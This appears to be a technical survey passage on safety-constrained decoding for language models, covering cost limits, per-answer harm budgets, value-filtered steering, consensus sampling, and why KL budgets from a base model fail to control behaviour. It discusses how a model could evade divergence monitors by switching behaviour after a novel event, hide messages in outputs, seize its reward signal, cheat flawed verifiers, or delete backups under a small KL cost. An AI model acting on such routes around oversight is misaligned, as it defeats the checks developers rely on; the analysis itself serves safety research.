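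The other requirements are also hard to meet. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a large model from scratch, though he thinks one with tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning is feasible at considerable expense. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen defends the assumption that users are blameless mainly by observing that people see copyrighted works all the time and still create original ones.

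Because blamelessness can't be checked, Cohen proposes a rule for compensation that doesn't depend on it. If a user's work infringes, the model's provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could check this by examining the data, without reconstructing what the user typed. The provider could pass the cost on to a data supplier that had promised a golden dataset.

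## Decoding under a limit on harm or on false alarms

A divergence budget limits harm only indirectly, because the bound depends on how often the base model causes harm. Some methods directly limit harm as measured by a cost model. Others limit how often steering changes an already safe answer, or compare the output's risk with that of the safest models in a group.

### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method, learns two scores from human comparisons, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Safe RLHF objective to decoding. Its method, LARA, is designed to maximize J over distributions whose cost, averaged over both prompts and answers, is at most a limit τ.

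LARA turns this limit into a single multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm. The combined score is

r(y) − λ · c(y),

where r is the reward and c the cost. For a given λ, the best distribution is the tilted distribution for this score. If its average cost is exactly τ, it also has the highest J within the limit, by the same argument as for a limit on KL. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so a binary search can find the right value. The developer draws and scores a set of answers once, then reweights them for each λ.

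In the four-answer example with β = 1, suppose C and D each have a cost of 1 and the other answers have none. Without a limit, the tilted distribution has an average cost of 0.55. Reducing it to 0.25 takes a λ of about 1.30, which lowers C's score from 2 to 0.70 and D's from 3 to 1.70.

The limit then holds exactly when a program samples whole answers from the tilted distribution, for example by rejection sampling. Chittepu and colleagues also apply the exact interpretation to best-of-N, but best-of-N only approximates a tilted distribution, and the matching β depends on N. With λ = 1.30, the average cost is 0.20 for best-of-4 and 0.63 for best-of-100, because D has the highest combined score and usually appears among 100 draws. A developer who uses best-of-N should therefore measure the average cost at the chosen N.

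With token-level guidance, λ is only a heuristic. Practical methods replace the exact value function with an estimated reward and cost for the partial answer, so they don't sample from the tilted distribution, and their average cost may exceed τ.

Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in λ when the developer estimates it from a finite sample, but the bound is very loose. Even if rewards, costs and λ never exceed 1 in absolute value and β is 1, the error term for drawing only 20 answers per prompt is about 345, while costs range only from −1 to 1. The evidence that 20 answers are enough therefore comes from experiments.

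The experiments used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 answers each. For best-of-20 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The average cost stayed within every achievable limit. Near the lowest achievable cost, λ rose tenfold for a small further reduction in cost, which left helpfulness with almost no weight. The limits are hard to interpret because a cost model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model, based on the cost of each model's existing answers.

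When separate reward and cost models were the judges, best-of-N with LARA had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods on 1,024 test prompts. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better overall. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities. Its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. That explanation is plausible, but the improvement may also be partly specific to this kind of cost model.

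A limit on the average also permits severe harm on a few prompts if the other answers are harmless enough.

### A limit on every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, require every answer's total harm score to stay within a limit. Their method, InferenceGuard, assumes a model that can score harm at each token and never gives a negative score, so a later apology can't lower the total.

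The program keeps track of the remaining budget z along with the text. Leaving out a discount factor, the update is

new z = old z − cost of the latest token.

With a harm budget of 10, an answer that has received harm scores of 4 and 3 has 3 left. This remaining budget, z, is combined with the text to form the augmented state, because the same continuation may be acceptable after a harmless beginning but not after a harmful one.

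The objective assigns an infinite penalty if z falls to zero or below, so any method that exhausts the budget with positive probability has an infinite expected penalty. Ji and colleagues conclude that an optimal method with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget with probability one. The theorem assumes that such a method exists and that the program finds it.

InferenceGuard approximates the optimum with a search that samples several blocks of tokens and keeps the best, as in block-wise decoding. A small network called a critic uses the base model's internal activations and the remaining budget to predict whether any budget will be left at the end and how well the finished answer will do on its task. The search heavily penalizes blocks that the critic predicts will exhaust the budget. If every block fails, the search samples again and avoids the tokens that the failed blocks had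 at the same positions. When the cost model can score unfinished answers directly, the search can use those scores without the critic.

Because the critic can be wrong and the search examines only some continuations, the theorem doesn't guarantee that InferenceGuard stays within the budget. On prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 91.04% of its answers stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. Both rates were the highest among the methods compared. Versions of best-of-N and beam search with a fixed penalty on harm exceeded the budget more often and were too cautious on prompts where the answers were already safe.

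Even the 100% result depends on the cost model, because Ji and colleagues count an answer as safe if its total cost is at most 10 according to the same kind of cost model that guides the search. A harmful answer that the cost model scores at zero would count as safe, and stronger search could make such answers more common, as with any flawed score. The result also doesn't show whether 10 is the right budget. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

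### A limit on altered safe answers

Steering can also make safe answers worse. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits how often this can happen. The method uses a value function V, here the probability that the base model will finish the current partial answer safely. It draws each token from the base model and rejects any token that would bring V below a threshold θ. An answer is therefore unchanged if V never falls below θ. A false alarm occurs when V falls below θ during an answer that would have ended safely.

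The proof follows the evidence that an answer will be unsafe. Let p be the probability of a safe answer before any text exists. The statistic after t tokens is

S = (1 − V)/V · p/(1 − p).

By Bayes' rule, S is the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1. Among safe answers, its average after the next token always equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has a chance of at most 1/L of ever reaching L. V falls below θ exactly when S rises above (1 − θ)/θ · p/(1 − p), so

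P(false alarm, given a safe answer) ≤ θ/(1 − θ) · (1 − p)/p.

The same bound follows from counting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are safe and θ is 0.2. Of the answers whose V falls below 0.2, fewer than a fifth would end safely, so there are at least four correct alarms for every false one. Since only 100 answers are unsafe, there can be at most 25 false alarms, or 2.8% of the safe answers. Raising θ to 0.5 raises the bound to 11%. For a mix of prompts, p is the overall share of safe answers.

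Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, with exact values, the filter never makes answers less safe on average and every partial answer it permits has at least a θ chance of ending safely. The second guarantee is weak at θ = 0.2, because a permitted partial answer can still have up to an 80% chance of ending unsafely.

The martingale argument doesn't hold for a learned estimate of V, so the method uses conformal risk control, a statistical technique, to calibrate θ on held-out safe answers from the base model. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen α. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. However, it doesn't limit harm, because an estimate unrelated to safety could meet a 5% limit on false alarms and miss nearly all the unsafe answers.

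In the experiments, a small network computed the estimate from the base model's internal activations. To save time, the program drew a fixed number of candidate tokens at each step and, if none passed, took the one with the highest estimate. The measured false-alarm rate closely followed α. At similar levels of safety, the answers stayed closer to the base model's than those from three other methods, including controlled decoding, and were about as helpful or more so.

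The table gives the share of harmless answers in a separate comparison.

| Prompts | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value filter | α for the value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

These gains came at high values of α. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter could alter up to 85% of the answers that were already safe. The two steering methods differ by clearly more than the standard errors of two to three points only on PKU-SafeRLHF. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers, so the results may partly reflect its errors.

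Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the value estimates. Even when the noise was twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, 87.5% to 94.5% of the answers produced with the filter were harmless, a higher share than the base model's on each of the three datasets.

### Agreement among several models

All these methods need some way to recognise harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider harm that no inspection of an output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their program repeats the following steps for up to R rounds:

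1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.

The program abstains if no round returns an answer. When s = 1, acceptance depends only on the smallest probability, much as in the copyright construction of Vyas and colleagues.

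For example, let two of three models be safe, so that k = 3 and s = 2. The third model always gives a harmful answer:

| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Unsafe model | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Harmless answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Harmful answer | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0003% |

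Picking a model at random and returning its answer would cause harm a third of the time. Consensus sampling almost always rejects the harmful answer, because both safe models assign it extremely low probability.

In any one round, the chance of returning y equals the average in the fifth column. This average can't exceed the average probability of y under the s safest models, whatever the other models do. Over R rounds, for any set A of harmful answers,

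p(A) ≤ R · (average probability of A under the s safest models).

The fifth column sums to Z, here 0.4. Each round returns an answer with probability Z, so the program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 5, it abstains 7.8% of the time and causes harm 2.3 times in a million, within the bound of 5 in a million. With R = 10, it abstains only 0.6% of the time, but the bound doubles to 10 in a million. The actual risk can't exceed 2.5 in a million for any R, because the harmful answer makes up only that share of the answers the program accepts. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method achieves a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

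The abstention rate depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the program abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, where R is the number of rounds. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the program's risk can then be up to 44 times the safe models' average.

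Overlap tends to shrink as answers get longer. In the earlier example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the correct sampler and the slightly biased one overlap by 0.81 at 100 tokens but only 0.02 at 10,000. At the lower overlap, the same guarantee takes about 460 rounds. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers. Each round also requires generating a whole answer and computing its probability under every model.

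Consensus sampling was tested on images from Janus-Pro-7B, with a fictitious 20-digit card number hidden in every image from one of three sources. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of these images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned such an image. It abstained 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and never with four. With only 30 prompts, however, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images reaches 12%. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely and the experiment did not test the method's main difficulty.

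The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. With R rounds, an unsafe model can influence each output by at most log2(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds, but it could spread a longer message over many outputs.

### Consensus without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer. The program runs the R rounds as before and saves the rejected answers. If it would otherwise abstain, it takes the s saved answers with the highest chances of acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the answer with the highest total.

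The risk bound gains an extra term:

p(A) ≤ R · (average probability of A under the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R, but it can be much larger than the original bound. In the three-model example with R = 5, the final choice sometimes comes down to one harmless answer and the harmful one. The program then returns the harmful answer, because the unsafe model is certain of it. The overall chance of harm rises from 2.3 in a million to at least 2%.

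The paper's experiments took the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models and simulated the unsafe ones by perturbing those probabilities. The experiments counted an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, regardless of its content. The last column of the table follows from the paper's other figures.

| Setting and method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
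| Safe majority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority, reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version returned far more answers from safe models, but it roughly doubled the number from unsafe ones. It is therefore better only when failing to answer is nearly as bad as giving a harmful answer. The high abstention rates also show that the extra term in the bound was not negligible in these tests.

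### Comparing the premises

Each guarantee depends on a premise that the decoding program can't check for itself.

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Main premise | Extra work when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARA | Average cost over prompts and answers | A correct cost model and representative calibration prompts | N answers, each with a reward and a cost |
| InferenceGuard | Cost of every answer, if the search is optimal | A correct cost model | Several blocks at each step, with critic or cost-model calls |
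| Value filter | Share of safe answers altered | Representative safe answers for calibration | Several candidate tokens at each step, with a small classifier |
| Consensus sampling | Risk relative to the s safest models | At least s safe models, with enough overlap to avoid frequent abstention | Up to R answers, each scored by k models |

The premise about calibration data is the easiest to check, because a developer can label a recent sample of answers and measure the false-alarm rate again. People can also check a cost model's verdicts, but finding rare errors takes many labels. The safety of the s models is hardest to establish when the harm is undetectable, because tests of their outputs would miss it too. A developer would then have to rely on other evidence, such as how independently the models were built.

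Jailbreaks can undermine all three premises. An adversarial prompt may look nothing like the calibration prompts and may lead to answers unlike any in the cost model's training data. The bound for consensus sampling still holds for such a prompt, but Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If a jailbreak makes each of the s safest models answer harmfully 10% of the time, the bound with R = 10 is 100%. Consensus sampling is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, because the attacker would need to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models.

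## When staying close to the base model does not control behaviour

Cost models, calibration data and groups of safe models all take work to obtain. A plain divergence budget seems to need only a well-behaved base model. The case for relying on one has three premises:

- The base model closely imitates people who would not do the harmful thing, so a model close to it is also close to those people.
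- A small divergence means a small change in the consequences of what the model writes.
- The base model itself does not do the harmful thing often enough to matter.

Any of these can be false while a decoding method stays exactly within its budget.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine the premise about imitation in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. (Lead author Michael Cohen is not the Cohen who wrote about copyright.) They study reinforcement learning, but their theorems compare distributions over outputs, so the results are also relevant to decoding.

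The simplest problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can each have a small divergence from a third while one has a large divergence from the other. Suppose careful people never do A, but a base model that imitates them does A 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the base model is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A steered model that copies the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does A.

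Training on human text reduces only the divergence of the people from the model. It heavily penalises a model for failing to predict what people write, but hardly penalises it for leaving a little probability on what they never write. More data helps slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has not occurred in n trials. After a million observations without some event A, an imitator that uses this rule still gives A a probability of about one in a million, and a steered model can make A certain while diverging from the imitator by 13.8 nats. A thousand times as much data increases the required divergence by only 6.9 nats.

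### Cheap policies in new situations

Laplace's rule assumes that the imitator has watched people in many similar cases. Cohen and colleagues study what happens when it has not. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable way of predicting the next action. It gives each one a prior weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people. No computer can run this procedure exactly.

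The theorem applies after an event E happens for the first time. For any target below the highest achievable expected reward, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected reward exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over everything it does after E, is at most the length of a particular program. That program contains a description of E, a description of the reward function, a number encoding the target reward, and a fixed amount of code for searching through possible actions. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy acts or on how the people being imitated behaved.

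The proof pairs every program in the imitator's mixture with a longer one, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows the high-reward policy. If the longer program has Δ extra bits, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ. The observations so far can't favour either program, because both have made identical predictions. When E happens, the longer programs therefore still hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight, and for every sequence of actions

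(probability under the high-reward policy) ≤ 2^Δ · (probability under the imitator).

The KL divergence is then at most 0.69 · Δ nats. (The paper divides by log 2 where its proof requires multiplying, which gives a valid limit about twice as large.) The max divergence has the same limit because the inequality covers every sequence. Constraining the max divergence instead of KL therefore gives no extra protection here, although it helps a lot with rare outcomes when the base model can be trusted.

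Cohen and colleagues say that the fixed code is short, but they don't give a value for Δ. If it were 1,000 bits, the policy would diverge from the base model by up to 693 nats, far more than most budgets for a single response allow. However, their theorem concerns an agent's whole lifetime, and a budget of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 693 nats after about 14,000 tokens. An agent with a lifetime budget could imitate the base model until E happened, then use all of its remaining budget to switch behaviour.

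As the training set grows, simple new events become rarer, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, an agent's billionth step is new when it happens, yet it has a very short description. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

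The theorem proves that a policy can earn high reward while staying close to the base model, but a real training run or decoder may not find that policy. The theorem also does not establish whether high reward is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work, which argues that a capable agent could secure maximal reward by seizing control of its own reward signal. Real language models are also, at best, rough approximations of Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues reply that a problem in such an ideal reasoner should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

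Replacing KL with total variation distance would make the problem worse. If a developer allows a distance of 0.1 in the four-answer example, the highest average score comes from moving 0.1 of probability from A, the worst answer, to D, the best, which raises D from 0.01 to 0.11. Even if the base model could never produce D, this limit would allow it 10% of the time, whereas any finite KL budget would exclude it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base model perfectly imitates the trusted people.

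### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. In a simulated conversation of 256 tokens, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an agent learned to write the teacher's. For each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small classifier rated the reply's sentiment.

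The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as is usual in RLHF. A small penalty had no effect once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, and a large one kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a budget for the whole conversation into the sampling step. At each token, the agent proposed new probabilities and set how much of its remaining budget to use. The program mixed the proposal with Mixtral's own probabilities to match that amount, drew a token and subtracted the token's log ratio from the budget.

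With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many more fit in the transcript. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them and staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in extra turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not make the spacing change and stayed silent less reliably.

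GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of pairs in which it chose the teacher with the smaller budget, with the unsteered base model counted as having a budget of zero.

| Pair | Smaller budget judged better | Smaller budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
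| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These figures come from three agents for each budget. The researchers trained a fourth agent with the 10-nat budget but discarded it because it had not learned to earn much reward. Leaving it out probably makes that budget look somewhat less protective.

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. They conclude that developers should consider total divergence.

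The budgets of 10 and 20 nats allow a lot of selection, since best-of-N needs an N of about 60,000 to reach a KL of 10 nats and about 1.3 billion to reach 20. The paper calls them fairly tight, and they do look tiny per token, at 0.04 and 0.08 nats. It is not very surprising that so much selection led to a strange way of scoring well on a crude classifier. The experiment did not include budgets below 10 nats, so it doesn't show whether a much smaller one would have kept the teacher talking.

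The link to imitation rests on an estimate by Cohen and colleagues, who doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, making this behaviour certain would require a divergence from real teachers of more than log 22,000, or about 10 nats, whereas a divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral nearly achieved it. Nobody has counted such conversations, and the estimate is weaker for an agent that is silent only part of the time.

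The paper reports that its experiment confirmed only part of the argument. The agent redirected an imitative model to a simple behaviour, silence, with a small one-time increase in divergence from the base model, which is the central step of the proof. The experiment did not confirm that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The outcome was also bad but not catastrophic.

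### Asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the people being imitated. Suppose there are two plausible models. The probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 under the first, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 under the second. The imitator then chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.7, and asks a person for help the other 30% of the time. It never chooses C because C has a probability of 0 under the first model.

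The imitator selects plausible models by going through them in order of weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight up to and including that model. If α is less than δ times the correct model's prior weight, the correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it stays, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the people's own. Any budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people, which the ordinary Bayesian imitator could not guarantee.

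Like consensus sampling, this method sometimes has to decline to act to keep its guarantee, and the imitator asks for help instead. An earlier theorem limits how often this happens by showing that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The imitator can therefore ask with a probability above 10% only a limited number of times. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator or a faithful approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues mention a group of separately trained models as a possible start, but are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

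Even an exact version would restrict what a model can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another answered that people can probably extend their idea of normal behaviour to new situations about as well as they can extend a reward. The first disagreed, arguing that someone can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to judge whether each step towards it was normal. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and claim only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

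*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the divergence budget but keeps the trusted people, called mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t (10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million).

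Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own choices never cause a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has already caused one. The second result addresses the weakness in the earlier theorem, where a simple new event gave the agent its opportunity. The method is again an ideal that no computer can run, and its safety depends on the mentors.

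### One decisive action in 2,000 tokens

Even if the base model imitates the trusted people perfectly, a small KL divergence from it can still allow a large change in consequences, because KL measures how improbable a change is, regardless of its effects.

Consider an agent that writes 2,000 tokens in the course of a task and at one point decides whether to delete a company's backups. The base model deletes them 0.1% of the time. Raising this to 20% costs

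0.2 · log(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.999) ≈ 0.88 nats.

A harmless change of style, such as a preference for shorter words, might cost 0.05 nats at every token.

| Change | Total KL (nats) | Average per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion rises from 0.1% to 20% | 0.88 | 0.0004 |
| Deletion rises from 0.1% to 90% | 5.9 | 0.003 |
| Deletion becomes certain | 6.9 | 0.003 |
| Harmless change of style | 100 | 0.05 |

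Monitoring the average divergence per token would clearly show the change of style but would probably miss the deletions. A total divergence budget large enough to allow the change of style would also allow more than a hundred decisions like the one in the first row.

Capping the divergence at every token works better than capping the average. If no token may exceed 0.05 nats, the chance of deletion at that one point can rise only to 2.3%. But an agent may face such a choice repeatedly. If it does so 100 times, with a 2.3% chance of deletion each time, the chance of at least one deletion is 90%, compared with 10% for the base model.

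Real models differ in this uneven way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, between the base model's next-token distributions and those of each version. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the SimpleRL version and more than 83% for the DAPO version, even though DAPO was trained without a KL penalty.

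The team then let the original model write answers to competition problems, but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to 8%. The replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. These experiments show that a few inconspicuous tokens can determine the outcome of a long text, although they measured correct answers, not harm, and don't give total divergences in nats.

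A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspects that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly restrains plans, so a model can cheat while still writing well. The opening post suggests that developers want to limit changes in outcomes rather than actions. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and co-authors, who found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed limiting changes in which situations an agent reaches.

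In the backup example, if the only recorded outcome is whether the backups survive, the change of style adds no divergence and the deletions still add 0.88 nats. A developer could then set the budget at 0.1 nats, which would hold the deletion rate below 4% without restricting style. However, someone has to choose which outcomes to record and build a program that recognises them, and that program is a verifier, subject to the same errors as other verifiers. The commenter who compared the silent teacher to an adversarial example (an input with small changes that fool a classifier) suggested a less specific version, which would require text to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. The commenter noted that this still needs testing.

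### Faults that the base model already has

A steered model identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but also has all its faults. If the base model gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of cases, a steered model can do so at the same rate and still meet any divergence budget.

Steering towards a flawed score can make unwanted behaviour much more common with only a small divergence from the base model. Suppose a base model cheats on 5% of programming tasks and the verifier scores each cheat 0.3 points above an honest attempt. In the tilted distribution with β = 0.1, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of e^3, or about 20, and the rate rises to 51%. The KL divergence from the base model is only 0.87 nats, because cheating was already fairly common.

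A KL penalty can preserve a fault that training would have reduced. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a checker that accepts both honest solutions and hacks. A strong penalty keeps the share of hacks among accepted answers close to the base model's. Whether this helps depends on whether training would otherwise raise or lower that share, and in these experiments the final share ranged from about 5% to 100%. In one setting where training had lowered the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled the improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

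*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once a model is close to the best possible J, the average score minus the KL penalty, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower J. If bad outputs make up a share a of the tilted distribution, the formula for J given at the beginning implies that removing them all lowers J by β · log(1/(1 − a)). For β = 0.1, this is 0.001 points when a is 1%, and 0.07 points in the cheating example. Removing a fault therefore lowers J only slightly, but the developer has to be able to recognise the fault, and the divergence term does not help with that.

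The base model in a decoding method may also be very different from any model that people had reason to trust. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models kept a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model during reinforcement learning. That is no longer true, as Lambert reports in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that GLM-5 and recent Kimi models use no such penalty. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, and left it out of their final method for training agents. Developers now concentrate on keeping the model being updated close to the copy that generates its training samples, which improves stability but doesn't keep either one close to the original model. A decoding budget measured from the finished model would allow any bad habits the model learned during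 training.

### Experiments with KL penalties

Most experiments on whether KL limits improve behaviour apply the limits during training, so they are only indirect evidence about decoding. They also use a penalty instead of a fixed budget.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high scores from a judge based on Qwen3-14B, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the resulting models exploited this judge to a similar extent, as measured by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model used as the standard of true quality. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier work by Leo Gao and co-authors, in which a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in true score.

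*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains why adjusting the weight of the divergence penalty may not help. A strong penalty keeps the model's performance close to the reference model's, while a weak one lets the model exploit errors in the score. An intermediate weight works well only if the reference model is capable or the score is fairly accurate.

The strongest evidence in favour concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to be misaligned.

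| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

On questions unrelated to the training data, the penalty reduced misalignment more than tenfold for every dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent, and the larger 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. On questions about the same subject as the training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by only 31% to 62%, and more than a third of the medical answers were still misaligned. The training examples directly rewarded bad medical advice, so the model kept giving it despite the penalty. Steering towards a flawed score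 resembles this harder case, because the score directly rewards the fault.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. When Kaczér and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, which the model had rarely seen, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty. They got better overall results by mixing in ordinary, well-behaved training data, selecting examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This worked with as little as 5% extra data, and it targets misbehaviour directly instead of penalising every kind of change.

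KL divergence is also a good measure of how much a model forgets. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and co-authors in which divergence from the original model, measured on a new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much ability the model lost on earlier tasks. They measured KL(p0 ‖ p), whereas decoding budgets limit KL(p ‖ p0), so the result doesn't carry over directly to decoding.

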